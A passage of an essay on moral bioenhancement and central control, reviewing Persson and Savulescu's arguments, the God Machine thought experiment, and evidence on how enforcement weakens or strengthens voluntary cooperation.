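The second premise is that harming people is easier than benefiting them. Most drivers could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, but few will ever have the chance to save as many. The British philosopher John Harris, in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), called this claim "totally implausible". His counterexample was Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who in December 2009 overpowered a man trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people on board. Persson and Savulescu reply in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011) that chances to save many lives are rare, because those lives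 must first be in danger. They compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if someone removes one card.

They are right about what individuals can usually do. But the risk of catastrophe depends more on whether attackers can outpace defenders, and their smallpox example is more useful for judging that. The final campaign to eradicate the disease took ten years and had to reach every country. Attackers who released the virus in major airports could start a global epidemic much faster.

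The third premise is that liberal democracies will not act in time, since a politician who proposes tough climate measures may lose the next election. Savulescu and Persson also use the jury theorem, a well-known argument for democracy, to argue against it. Suppose 10,001 people vote independently and each has a 51 per cent chance of choosing the better policy. The majority will then choose it about 98 per cent of the time. If selfishness and short-sightedness lower each voter's chance to 49 per cent, the majority will choose it only about 2 per cent of the time. Real voters are not independent, because they follow the same parties and media, so neither figure describes an actual election. The theorem also implies that a very small improvement in voters could be enough, which supports using education as much as it supports using drugs.

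Persson and Savulescu's last premise is that education alone has achieved too little. Buddha, Confucius and Socrates taught more than two thousand years ago, and people still can't be trusted with the power they have. Persson and Savulescu therefore want to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice by biological means as well. They believe both traits have a biological basis, partly because identical twins resemble each other in them and because women seem to be more empathetic than men on average. They suggest that one way to strengthen these traits would be to make men more like women in this respect. But the difference between the sexes is weak evidence for a biological cause, because boys and girls also grow up differently.

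Persson and Savulescu's own figures suggest that education and institutions have achieved a good deal. They quote the psychologist Steven Pinker, who calculated that if twentieth-century wars had killed the same share of people as wars in a typical tribal society, two billion would have died instead of 100 million. That twentyfold difference came about without moral drugs. Persson and Savulescu answer that a single outbreak of violence could now kill everyone. That danger is a good reason to want faster progress, but it does not show that biological methods are the way to get it.

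They also claim less than some critics suggest. In 2011 they admitted that the techniques "are not imminent" and might come too late. In *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement* they say they never proposed a "magic bullet", only one part of an approach that also includes cultural and social measures. A case for more research is much easier to accept than the claim that humanity cannot survive without biological treatment.

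### The God Machine

*Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine* (2012) describes the most extreme version of the idea, a thought experiment in which a supercomputer monitors everyone's mental states. When someone is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, the machine changes their mind within nanoseconds, and they never notice. It does not intervene in petty theft or tax evasion, because interfering with freedom is bad in itself and can be justified only if it prevents something worse.

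In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), Persson and Savulescu return to the machine and explain that it goes further than law, since people can break a law but could not perform an act that the machine blocks. They also imagine an elected assembly that reviews borderline cases. But killing and torturing innocent people would stay permanently blacklisted, and if assembly members were about to lift that ban, the machine would change their minds too.

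The God Machine is a form of central control that works inside people's minds. It monitors everyone and enforces a ban on certain acts. In the yearly model of risk, it would raise the share of intercepted attempts to 100 per cent without reducing anyone's wish to attack. Persson and Savulescu accept that such a mechanism is not moral enhancement, because it improves nobody's motives. They don't expect anyone to build it in the foreseeable future, and use it to ask what exactly people would find objectionable about it.

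### The freedom to fall

Harris objects that goodness requires the ability to be bad. In Milton's *Paradise Lost*, God says he made humans "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall", and Harris thinks people who could not do wrong would deserve no credit for doing right.

Persson and Savulescu reply with the example of a person who stays in a room because they want to, unaware that the door is locked. The person stays freely, since the lock doesn't affect the decision. In the same way, someone who never considers murder acts no differently under the God Machine than without it, and deserves the same credit. Moral bioenhancement would interfere even less, because a treated person would find it impossible to torture a child only in the sense that a decent person does today.

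The reply works well for people whom the machine never has to stop, but it doesn't address who controls the machine. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues in *Better living through chemistry* that people can be unfree even if the machine never intervenes. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that freedom means not living under someone else's power, so a slave is unfree even when the master is kind.

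The freedom to fall is a weak objection when the harm would be catastrophic. Few people would think it worth risking a billion lives so that a would-be mass murderer could freely choose not to kill. Persson and Savulescu argue that whatever people learn from committing atrocities is worth far less than what the victims lose. Pettit's idea is harder to dismiss, because anyone who controlled a machine that could block murder could also use it to block a protest.

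Harris's more practical objection is that a treatment might weaken feelings that morality needs, such as anger at someone who tortures the people we love. Greater empathy can also lead people to act wrongly, as in Sparrow's example of a judge who acquits a guilty defendant out of sympathy. Harris would rather improve people's reasoning, since prejudice often rests on false beliefs. Persson and Savulescu respond that many people already know what is right but lack the motive to do it, which better reasoning would not supply. Both sides have a point, since a fanatic may be acting on false beliefs, while a careless technician may already know the rules.

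### Better people and equal citizens

In *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* (2014), Sparrow asks what would happen to political equality if the treatment worked. It would probably work better on some people than on others, and scientists who could produce the effect could presumably also measure it. Citizens would then know whose biology made them morally better. Plato wanted a class of wise guardians to govern, and the enhanced could claim power on similar grounds.

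One reply is that citizens have equal votes because laws affect all of them, whatever their character. Sparrow himself mentions another, that excluding unenhanced people could make a country unstable. He also thinks critics exaggerate how much people disagree about morality, since almost everyone condemns murder and torture. But cultures differ over how altruistic a good person should be and how much more they owe their families than strangers, so a government could not choose the dose without taking sides.

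Sparrow's more serious worry is that the treatment would fail and rulers would claim it had worked. They could do this without any scientific breakthrough. Authoritarian leaders often say that only they can be trusted to govern in the national interest, and a moral test that nobody could easily disprove would help them make that case.

### From volunteers to secret treatment

A voluntary programme would miss the most dangerous people, because someone who wants to kill millions is unlikely to ask for a drug that removes the wish. Suppose the treatment works perfectly and 90 per cent of the public takes it, but only 10 per cent of an apocalyptic residual of 8,000 people do. That leaves 7,200 possible attackers, and by the method used earlier to reconstruct Bostrom's estimate, the risk falls by only about 1 per cent.

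Volunteers would be scarce for ordinary problems as well. Carter, who opposes paying people to enrol, thinks most would not believe they needed treatment. Sparrow adds that people selfish enough to leave emission cuts to others would also leave it to others to take the drug. A voluntary programme against climate change would therefore depend on people already having the public spirit it is meant to create.

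The Serbian philosopher Vojin Rakić defends voluntary moral enhancement. In *Voluntary moral enhancement and the survival-at-any-cost bias* (2014), he discusses the assumption that humanity should survive no matter what must be sacrificed. He believes that compulsory treatment would take away people's freedom to do right intentionally, and so destroy part of what makes human life worth saving. In *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement* (2016), he and Milan Ćirković, who feared that surveillance would radicalise people, argue that voluntary treatment could spare humanity a choice between extinction and illiberal rule. This would work only if the few dangerous people volunteered or the volunteers could restrain them.

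Gibson (2020), in *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*, proposes that treating volunteers could also improve the behaviour of everyone else. Bad behaviour spreads from person to person like a disease, so a programme could work as vaccination does, by treating enough people to stop the spread. In the standard formula, if each case leads on average to R others, the share of people who need immunity is 1 − 1/R, which is half the population if R is 2 and three-quarters if R is 4. The idea is plausible for habits that people copy from colleagues, such as bribery or cutting corners in a laboratory. It is much less useful against a lone attacker, or against a sect whose members mix mainly with one another and all refuse the treatment.

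In 2008, Persson and Savulescu wrote that a safe and effective treatment to improve moral motives should be "obligatory, like education or fluoride in the water", because the people who most needed it would be least inclined to take it. They defended this position in 2013, but Gibson reports that their later work has moved away from it. Sparrow thinks a compulsory programme would in practice mean something like putting drugs in the water supply, spraying cities from the air or genetically modifying the next generation.

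A government could instead compel only those it considered dangerous. *The moral bioenhancement of psychopaths* (Sirgiovanni and Garasic, 2020) examines Baccarini and Malatesti's argument for coercing people who are diagnosed as psychopaths using a standard checklist. By common estimates, roughly 1 per cent of adults are psychopaths, so the programme would treat tens of millions of people worldwide to reach a few thousand possible attackers. It would also miss attackers who were not psychopaths, such as members of an apocalyptic sect who believed they were saving souls.

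In *Compulsory moral bioenhancement should be covert* (2018), the bioethicist Parker Crutchfield argues that if treatment ought to be compulsory, people should not know they are receiving it. He regards compulsory treatment as a public health measure, and thinks a secret programme would protect values such as liberty, equality and autonomy better than an open one. For example, nobody would have to force treatment on people who had refused it. In *Moral Enhancement and the Public Good* (2021), he extends the argument to pandemics, climate change and asteroid impacts.

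Alexander Zambrano objects that covert treatment does not meet the conditions for restricting liberty to protect public health, and that it undermines autonomy more than open treatment does. Crutchfield disputes both points in *It is better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement* (2019). The practical problems are at least as serious. People who did not know about a drug could not link side effects to it or vote to stop it. If they found out, many would stop trusting tap water and vaccines. The officials in charge would know about the programme and could exempt themselves, although they would be among the most powerful people in the country.

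| Scheme | What the authorities have to do | Who escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary treatment | Offer it | Anyone who refuses |
| Paid treatment | Offer money and check who complies | Attackers who don't want the money |
| Compulsory treatment | Find and treat people who refuse | People in hiding, states that do not take part |
| Covert treatment | Treat everyone and keep it secret | The officials who run it |
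| God Machine | Monitor every mind | Whoever controls the machine |

Each scheme in the table tries to close a gap in the one above it by giving the authorities more power and the public less choice. The programme is meant to reduce the need for policing by changing people's values, but it ends up needing more intrusive policing than Bostrom's freedom tags. Savulescu and Persson recognise part of this difficulty in what they call the bootstrapping problem, which is that the people who develop and choose the treatments will have the same moral faults as everyone else.

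### What drugs, training and teaching have achieved

Oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and bonding, once looked like the most promising moral drug, but early evidence that it increases trust did not hold up in a larger study. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld and colleagues gave male students a nasal spray before a game in which they could entrust money to a stranger. Those who received oxytocin were about twice as likely to hand over the maximum, but each group had only 29 people. In 2020 a team that included one of the original researchers repeated the experiment with 677 people and found no overall effect on trust. Even if oxytocin did reliably increase trust, a more trusting laboratory manager would be easier to deceive.

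Drugs that act on serotonin have shown clearer effects. Molly Crockett and colleagues (2015) asked volunteers how much money they would give up to prevent painful electric shocks. A single dose of the antidepressant citalopram raised the amount considerably, both for shocks to strangers and for shocks to the volunteers themselves, so the drug seems to have made them more averse to harm in general. In an earlier experiment, citalopram also made people less willing to approve of harming one person to save several. This reluctance might restrain a president considering a nuclear strike, but it could also discourage an officer from shooting someone about to release a pathogen.

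Psychedelic drugs can increase empathy for a few hours. Thomas Pokorny and colleagues found in 2017 that psilocybin, the active substance in magic mushrooms, made volunteers respond more strongly to other people's emotions but did not change their moral decisions. The setting probably matters a lot. Aum Shinrikyo gave its followers LSD in initiation rituals, and the sect still attacked the Tokyo underground. *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers*, a plan for a review of the ethical arguments, notes the underlying difficulty that people disagree about what moral improvement is.

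Electrical or magnetic brain stimulation is similarly limited. According to *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, it is likely to change only specific capacities, and not always in the desired direction. For instance, more empathy may make people kinder to their own group and harsher when they retaliate against outsiders.

Training without drugs has had at least as much success. The table gives the main results, including two from education and therapy.

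| Intervention | People studied | Result | Period measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxytocin, 2005 | 58 | 45% gave the maximum, against 21% on placebo | One session |
| Oxytocin, 2020 | 677 | No overall effect on trust | One session |
| Citalopram, 2015 | 89 | Paid 73p per shock to spare a stranger, against 44p on placebo | One dose |
| Psilocybin, 2017 | 32 | More emotional empathy, same moral decisions | One dose |
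| Compassion training, 2013 | 41 | Spent $1.14 to help a cheated stranger, against $0.62 after other training | Two weeks |
| University class on eating meat, 2020 | 495 | Share of meals with meat fell from 52% to 45% | A few weeks |
| Therapy and cash in Liberia | 999 | Robbery, drug dealing and similar acts about half as common | Ten years |

Later research makes the compassion result from Helen Weng and colleagues less impressive. Ute Kreplin, Miguel Farias and Inti Brazil pooled randomised trials of meditation in 2018 and found no effect on aggression or prejudice. Compassion increased only when the comparison group did nothing and when the meditation teacher had also co-written the study, which suggests that expectations explain part of the benefit. Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues' test of the class on meat, with students in California, is more convincing because the researchers checked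 purchases at campus restaurants instead of asking students what they ate.

The Liberian trial is the best evidence that an intervention can reduce serious wrongdoing for years. Christopher Blattman and colleagues recruited men in Monrovia who were involved in crime and violence, and randomly assigned them to eight weeks of group therapy, a $200 grant, both or neither. The therapy taught them to control their impulses and to see themselves as ordinary members of society. Ten years later, men who received both committed about half as many antisocial acts as those who received neither. The therapy helped men who had agreed to take part and had something to gain from a different life.

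None of these interventions is strong enough to support the argument of *Unfit for the Future*. Even if the Liberian programme had the same effect on people who want to destroy civilisation, it would only halve their number, which on Bostrom's assumptions would reduce the risk by less than a tenth. None has the necessary reach either. The researchers studied people who had volunteered or enrolled in a class, and most studies measured effects for hours or weeks.

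It would also be extremely hard to find out whether a better treatment worked. If one person in a million would attempt mass murder during a trial, researchers would need more than 90 million participants to have a good chance of detecting that a treatment had halved that rate. With far fewer people, they could test its effect on common behaviour such as theft, fighting or breaches of laboratory rules, but they would then have to assume it worked equally well on the rare person who wanted to kill millions.

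## How control weakens or strengthens the values it depends on

Central control needs cooperation from the people under it, because no government can watch everyone or punish every offender. People who already think a rule is right cooperate voluntarily, but researchers have found that enforcing the rule can make them either more or less willing to follow it.

### Why enforcement needs willing people

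Suppose a city has a million adults, and its inspectors can investigate 10,000 violators of a rule each year. If 99 per cent of adults follow the rule willingly, there are 10,000 violators and the inspectors can investigate all of them. If the willing share falls to 90 per cent, there are 100,000 violators, and each has a one in ten chance of being investigated. The lower risk then tempts more people to break the rule. A city with the same inspectors and penalties can therefore have almost universal obedience or widespread defiance.

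Police also learn about many crimes from the public, and people who fear or despise the police may not call them. In 2014 the New America think tank examined the cases of 225 people charged in the United States with jihadist terrorism. Informants, tips from local communities and other traditional methods had started most of the investigations, while the NSA's bulk telephone records had started at most 1.8 per cent.

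The officials who enforce a rule come from the same society as everyone else. In 1920 the United States banned the manufacture and sale of alcohol. Juries often refused to convict bootleggers, and many police officers took bribes from them. In 1923 New York State repealed its own enforcement law and left enforcement to a small federal force. The temperance campaign had won a constitutional amendment without persuading the people who would have to apply it, and the country repealed the amendment in 1933.

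### When a fine looks like a price

Crowding out occurs when enforcing or paying for an action weakens a person's own motive to do it. The British social researcher Richard Titmuss argued in 1970 that paying blood donors would undermine their sense of civic duty. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, 1997) explains that economists had generally expected higher payments to bring in more blood, because they assumed that the effect of money adds to the effect of altruism. *From the Price to the Crowding Effect* (Frey, 1997) applies the same idea to regulation and argues that stricter rules can also reduce people's own motivation.

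Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, ran the best-known experiment at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at four o'clock, and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parents were late. After the researchers had observed the centres for four weeks, six chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who came at least ten minutes late. Twelve weeks later they dropped the fine without giving a reason. The other four never had a fine.

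| Late pick-ups per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled where there was a fine and stayed high after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations. The first is that parents had seen the teacher's waiting as a favour they shouldn't abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy for less than a babysitter, who cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The second is that the contract didn't say what would happen to parents who came late. They might have feared that the centre would expel their child, then concluded from the fine that they faced nothing worse than a small charge.

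Gneezy and Rustichini say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right. If the fine destroyed parents' sense of obligation, then enforcement itself did the harm. But if parents only learned that the centre was lenient, the mistake was setting the fine too low, and a larger one might have worked without damaging anyone's values.

After the Israeli economist Ariel Rubinstein raised questions about the study, Gneezy and Rustichini used some of his suggestions in a follow-up. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005) reports the same increase at ten centres over 18 weeks, with the largest rise among families who had often been late before. The result has been harder to find outside their own work. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the day-care situation to online survey respondents. The respondents expected to be late less often if there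 was a fine, and their moral view of lateness did not shift in the way the crowding-out explanation predicts. But people may be poor judges of how they would react to a real fine.

Real fines for late pick-ups worked in the Paris suburb of Asnières-sur-Seine, which introduced them at its 32 after-school centres in January 2013. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, found that late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had included parents in a working group and justified the fine by the trouble lateness caused the staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. Deschamps and Pénin think these features explain the difference from Haifa. But they had no comparison group, and the town introduced everything together, so nobody can tell which feature mattered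 most. The threat of exclusion supports the leniency explanation, because parents had no reason to think a fine was the worst that could happen.

### Paying people to accept a danger

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee studied crowding out in a higher-stakes case, asking residents of Swiss communities whether they would accept a nuclear waste repository nearby, first without compensation and then with it. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) reports that the offer reduced acceptance from 50.8 to 24.6 per cent in a survey of 305 people and from 41.0 to 27.4 per cent in another of 206, and that the size of the offer made no difference. People who had been ready to do their duty may have resented an attempt to buy their consent. Or they may have taken the money as a sign of danger, much as the parents in Haifa may have taken the fine as a sign of leniency.

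Later work supports the finding that money is a poor way to win consent, but it is less clear that money usually reduces consent. *Does financial compensation increase the acceptance of power lines?* (2017) reports a large randomised experiment in Germany, in which payments to the community had no effect and payments to individuals lowered acceptance. Resentment or suspicion of danger could explain the drop. *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* (Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues, 1990) reports a survey of 1,001 residents about a planned site at Yucca Mountain. An offer of yearly payments did not significantly reduce opposition. The perceived risk to future generations and trust in the Department of Energy mattered more.

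People also care about how the decision is made. Krütli, Stauffacher and colleagues asked Swiss respondents to rank descriptions of how the authorities might choose a nuclear waste site, and respondents ranked those with a fair process highest. In *Nuclear Waste in My Backyard*, Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues (2022) combined payments with a local referendum in a randomised choice experiment and concluded that the two together could overcome local opposition.

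Voters in the Swiss canton of Nidwalden rejected a radioactive waste repository at Wellenberg in 1995 and again in 2002. The national parliament then took away the cantons' veto, but kept a long public consultation and the possibility of a national vote. A 2023 survey by gfs.bern, *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance*, found that 84 per cent of respondents agreed that waste produced in Switzerland should stay in the country. Removing the local veto evidently did not turn the country against the project. But the organisation that will build the repository paid for the survey, and 24 per cent of respondents said the question didn't interest them as long as the site was not in their neighbourhood.

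### Control as a sign of distrust

Control can offend people even when they lose nothing by it. In 2006 the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld published an experiment in which one player, the agent, received 120 points and chose how many to give to another, the principal, who got double that amount. The principal could first impose a minimum gift or leave the agent free. A selfish agent gives nothing when free and the minimum when controlled, so a principal facing selfish agents should always impose the minimum.

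| Minimum the principal could impose | Average gift when imposed | Average gift when left free |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.2 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 17.5 | 23.0 |
| 20 | 25.4 | 26.7 |

Principals did better in every case by setting no minimum. Many agents said they took a minimum as a sign of distrust or low expectations. Agents gave more when the experimenters fixed a minimum of 10 than when their own principal chose it, which suggests that they objected to the principal's distrust more than to the limit.

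The effect seems real but smaller than this. In a study published in 2012, Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the two weaker versions four times with 476 people. Some agents again gave less when controlled, but the loss was usually smaller than what the principal gained by forcing selfish agents to give something.

A formula shows when the resentment would outweigh the gain. Let v be the share of people who comply willingly, c the share of the others whom enforcement makes comply, and e the share of the population who stop complying willingly because of it. Compliance under enforcement is then

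(v − e) + (1 − v + e)c.

This is higher than v only if

e < c(1 − v)/(1 − c).

If 90 per cent of people comply willingly and enforcement makes half of the rest comply, it lowers overall compliance once it alienates more than 10 per cent of the population. If 99 per cent comply willingly, alienating just over 1 per cent is enough. Weak enforcement is therefore most likely to backfire where people were already behaving well. Enforcement that makes 90 per cent of the unwilling comply can alienate many more people and still raise compliance, but compliance will collapse if the enforcement ever stops.

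### Fair treatment and the duty to obey

Legitimacy is people's belief that an authority has the right to be obeyed. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), and 804 of them again a year later. He asked how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering and shoplifting. People obeyed more often if they considered the authorities legitimate or the offences wrong, and these beliefs mattered more than the perceived risk of getting caught. Their view of the authorities depended heavily on whether the police and courts had listened to them, treated them with respect and decided impartially, even when the decision went against them.

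Tyler's results rest on what people told him, and law-abiding people may already like the police more. Researchers have therefore run experiments that try to change how fairly the police behave. In Queensland, officers at randomly chosen roadside breath tests followed a script in which they explained the test's purpose, invited comments and thanked the driver. Among drivers who returned a questionnaire, those at the scripted tests thought better of the police, but only about one in eight drivers returned it. When researchers repeated the trial in Scotland, drivers' opinions got slightly worse. The researchers suspected that the officers resented how their superiors had introduced the scheme, which would mean that its success also depended on treating officers fairly.

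David Weisburd and colleagues (2022) trained officers in fair treatment and compared their patrols with ordinary ones at 120 crime hot spots in three American cities. Recorded crime was 14 per cent lower where the trained officers worked, and they made far fewer arrests. Yet residents there did not consider the police more legitimate. Fair treatment may therefore reduce crime, but the evidence that it does so by increasing legitimacy is still weak.

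### Compulsion in the pandemic

Towards the end of Germany's first COVID-19 lockdown in spring 2020, Katrin Schmelz asked 4,799 people there how they felt about measures against the virus, both as recommendations and as orders. Many supported a measure less if the government enforced it. Schmelz calls this reaction control aversion. It was rare for masks, which people wear in public, but common for vaccines, which enter the body, and for a contact-tracing app, which records where people have been or whom they have met.

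Control aversion was less common among people who trusted the government and among those who grew up in communist East Germany. When Schmelz and the economist Samuel Bowles surveyed the panel again that autumn, opposition to compulsory vaccination had grown, while support for voluntary vaccination had held steady. They warned that a mandate could leave a government with many more people unwilling to be vaccinated than persuasion would.

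These surveys measured attitudes, and behaviour did not always follow them. In 2021 several countries required people to show a certificate of vaccination, recovery or a negative test to enter places such as restaurants. Melinda Mills and Tobias Rüttenauer compared six of these countries with similar ones without the rule. They found that vaccination rose in France, Italy, Israel and Switzerland, but found no clear effect in Germany or Denmark. A French analysis by Jeremy Ward and colleagues found that the certificate got many people vaccinated without removing their doubts. This met the immediate need but did not help the government with its next request. Austria went further and made vaccination compulsory for adults in February 2022, but suspended the law a month later, before the police had begun to enforce it.

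In 2025 Schmelz and Bowles published a similar survey of more than 3,000 Germans about climate policy. Mandates that limited home heating or meat consumption met even stronger control aversion than the pandemic measures had, including among people who already lived in a climate-friendly way. Opposition was weaker among people who thought a measure was effective and did not intrude on their privacy. The survey can't show that a real mandate would make people abandon their green habits, but it suggests that a government that imposed one could lose some of its most willing supporters.

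### Laws that people came to support

Some laws have made people more willing to do what they require. In March 2004 Ireland banned smoking in workplaces, including pubs. Geoffrey Fong and colleagues interviewed smokers in Ireland and in the United Kingdom, which had no such ban yet, before the Irish law and about eight months after it. Among Irish smokers, support for a total ban rose from 13 to 46 per cent for pubs and from 43 to 67 per cent for workplaces in general. Support rose less in the United Kingdom. This evidence is unusually strong because smokers were the people the law restricted most.

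Seat belt use followed a similar course. About 40 per cent of people in the front seats of British cars wore a belt before it became compulsory in January 1983, and more than 90 per cent did soon afterwards. In the United States the share rose from about 14 per cent in the early 1980s to over 90 per cent today, as states passed seat belt laws. New Hampshire still does not require adults to wear a belt, but about three-quarters do. That share is lower than in other states, but much higher than it would be if people wore belts only to avoid a fine.

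Smoking bans and seat-belt laws had the advantage that other people can see whether someone obeys, so customers and passengers do much of the enforcing. The laws also made most people try the new behaviour, and they found that pubs still filled up and seat belts were not much of a nuisance. The laws changed what people expected of others too. In Granovetter's model of crowds, each person joins in once enough others have, so a law that gets a large group to act at once can lead the rest to follow, after which the behaviour needs little policing.

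Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Paluck surveyed 1,063 Americans several times before and after the Supreme Court ruled for same-sex marriage in June 2015. After the ruling, respondents thought that more Americans supported same-sex marriage, but their own attitudes had not changed. In a separate experiment before the ruling, people who read that a favourable decision was likely became somewhat more supportive themselves. The real ruling came after years of public argument, when many people had already made up their minds. A court can therefore change a social norm quickly, because a norm depends on beliefs about other people, but personal values may change more slowly or not at all.

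How a law affects attitudes can also depend on who imposes it. Eugene Ofosu and colleagues (2019) analysed anti-gay bias among volunteers who took tests on a research website. Bias fell faster in states after they legalised same-sex marriage themselves, but rose in states where the 2015 Supreme Court ruling imposed it. These states were more conservative to begin with, so the ruling may not be the only cause, but the rise is what one would expect if people resent a rule from outside.

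Enforcement can also reassure people who are willing to cooperate but don't want others to exploit them. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter (2008) tested this with students in 16 cities. Each member of a four-person group had 20 tokens. A token put into a common fund paid 0.4 to every member, so it earned the group 1.6 but left the giver 0.6 worse off. Members could then pay to reduce one another's earnings. In Boston and Copenhagen they mostly punished people who gave little, and contributions were high. In Athens and Muscat many also punished generous members, and contributions stayed much lower. Punishing the generous was more common where trust in the rule of law was weak and more people excused tax evasion or fare dodging. In these groups, punishment strengthened a norm of cooperation only where people already shared one.

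### Tight cultures, trust and infection

The psychologist Michele Gelfand calls a culture tight if it has strict norms and punishes people who break them, and loose if it tolerates deviance. She and her colleagues compared Covid-19 cases and deaths in 57 countries up to October 2020. After adjusting for income, inequality, age and other factors, they estimated that very loose countries had 7,132 cases and 183 deaths per million people, while very tight ones had 1,428 cases and 21 deaths.

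These differences are large, but tightness may not explain all of them. Several tight countries were in East and South-East Asia, where governments and citizens had learned from the SARS outbreak of 2003. Countries also differed in how many infections they detected and how honestly they reported deaths. New Zealand is fairly loose, yet it kept deaths very low by closing its borders early. The study also ended before vaccines arrived, when the countries that had avoided infection still had most of the pandemic ahead of them.

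A study of 177 countries and territories in *The Lancet* (2022) found fewer infections up to September 2021 where people trusted their government and one another more. The researchers estimated that there would have been 13 per cent fewer infections if trust in government everywhere had matched the level in the top quarter of countries, and 40 per cent fewer if trust in other people had done so. Official measures of how well a country had prepared for a pandemic were not associated with fewer infections.

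Countries with high trust, such as Denmark, also tend to be rich and well governed, with good health care and homes where people can isolate. Statistical adjustment can only partly remove these differences. Good government may also produce both high trust and low infection rates. Olivier Bargain and Ulugbek Aminjonov avoided some of these problems by comparing regions within Europe. When governments imposed lockdowns in March 2020, people reduced their movements more in regions where residents had reported higher trust in politicians before the pandemic. Trust made government control more effective in those regions.

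### When control builds support

Six conditions account for most of the difference between the successes and the failures.

| | Control tends to build support when | Control tends to erode support when |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness beforehand | Many people hold back because others don't comply | Nearly everyone complies already |
| Decision | Those affected had a say | An outsider imposed the rule |
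| Message | It protects other people | It treats people as suspects |
| Penalty | It expresses serious disapproval | It looks like a small fee |
| Reach | It covers conduct in public | It covers the body, the home or private messages |
| Trust | People think the authority is honest and competent | People doubt its motives |

The effect of having a say in the rules has the best experimental support. Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman (2010) let groups vote on whether to fine members who failed to cooperate, but a computer sometimes overrode the vote. The fine increased cooperation more when the group had chosen it than when the computer had imposed it. The comparison accounted for how each person had voted, so the difference did not arise only because cooperative people vote for fines. The evidence on trust comes mostly from surveys, so it is harder to tell whether trust causes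 support or merely accompanies it.

*Motivation Crowding Theory* (Frey and Jegen, 2001), a review, reaches the compatible conclusion that outside intervention can undermine people's own motivation under some conditions and strengthen it under others. As an example of strengthening, Frey reports from his Swiss research that chances to take part in referendums tend to increase civic virtue and honest tax payment.

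A licensing system for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens could meet most of the conditions. It applies to a small profession whose members can help write the rules, and it governs their conduct at work. Careful scientists also gain if their careless competitors have to meet the same standard. But if inspectors treated every biologist as a potential terrorist, they could lose the help of people who would otherwise report a suspicious order or a colleague in trouble.

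### Strict control meets a demand for autonomy

Bostrom's freedom tags fail most of these conditions. They monitor people in their homes, treat everyone as a suspect and, as a worldwide system, leave any one community with little say. They would be hardest to introduce in societies where personal autonomy and participation are emerging values, because people who score high on Welzel's index of emancipative values are likely to object to such monitoring.

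Since members of the apocalyptic residual have no sense of civic duty for the tags to crowd out, the danger lies in how everyone else responds, especially the people who run the system. If one freedom officer in 1,000 ignored alarms out of sympathy or disgust, about one plotter in 1,000 would slip through, which is the most that a system required to stop 99.9 per cent of plotters could miss. The Wikipedia research suggests that fear of surveillance also makes some people avoid lawful activities, and frightened people may be less willing to speak to officials about anything.

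In the German survey, people raised in East Germany objected less to enforcement, which is some direct evidence that values matter here. If growing up under a coercive government makes people more tolerant of coercion, each generation that grows up freer should tolerate it less. But East and West Germans differ in many other ways, and people can value freedom without being hostile to rules. Danes and Swedes are among the most emancipative people in Welzel's surveys, yet they pay high taxes and generally trust their officials. They have also had a good deal of influence over the laws they obey.

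In Iran, values changed even though people had little influence. The Islamic Republic made the headscarf compulsory for women in 1983. In September 2022 Mahsa Amini, aged 22, died after the morality police arrested her for allegedly wearing hers improperly, and the security forces killed hundreds of people in the protests that followed. The government kept power, but severe punishment did not restore willing compliance, and many women stopped covering their hair. In December 2024 the government feared further unrest and held back a harsher law that parliament had already passed.

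China's zero-COVID policy lost support much faster. Early lockdowns kept deaths low, and many people accepted them. In November 2022, after almost three years of repeated lockdowns and testing, a fire in an Ürümqi apartment block killed ten people, and many Chinese blamed pandemic barriers for delaying the rescue. Protests broke out in several cities, and the government dropped most of the controls on 7 December. It is hard to say how much the protests mattered, because the economic cost and the more contagious Omicron variant also contributed. Still, even controls with such an urgent purpose had become difficult to maintain, and Bostrom's system might have to last for generations without the public ever seeing the catastrophe it prevented.

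People's willingness to cooperate can be slow to return once lost. Parents in Haifa kept arriving late after the fine ended, and Indian men continued to avoid vasectomies after the sterilisation drive of the 1970s. A government that imposes strict control and then relaxes it may therefore find people less cooperative than they were before the control began.

Giving people a say reduces this danger but creates the risk that they will refuse. Nidwalden's voters rejected the nuclear waste repository twice, and Switzerland had decades to look for another site. A government that asked its citizens to approve close monitoring of a technology able to kill billions might not have that long, and if it overruled them, it would still need the cooperation of people who had rejected the monitoring.

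## The risk of control that cannot be reversed

India's voters removed Indira Gandhi's government in 1977, and China's leaders dropped their zero-COVID controls in 2022. Both governments did lasting harm, but their policies ended. A world authority strong enough to prevent every catastrophe might be able to stay in power whatever people thought of it. That would be a lock-in, a situation that is nearly impossible to reverse.

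### What has ended tyrannies so far

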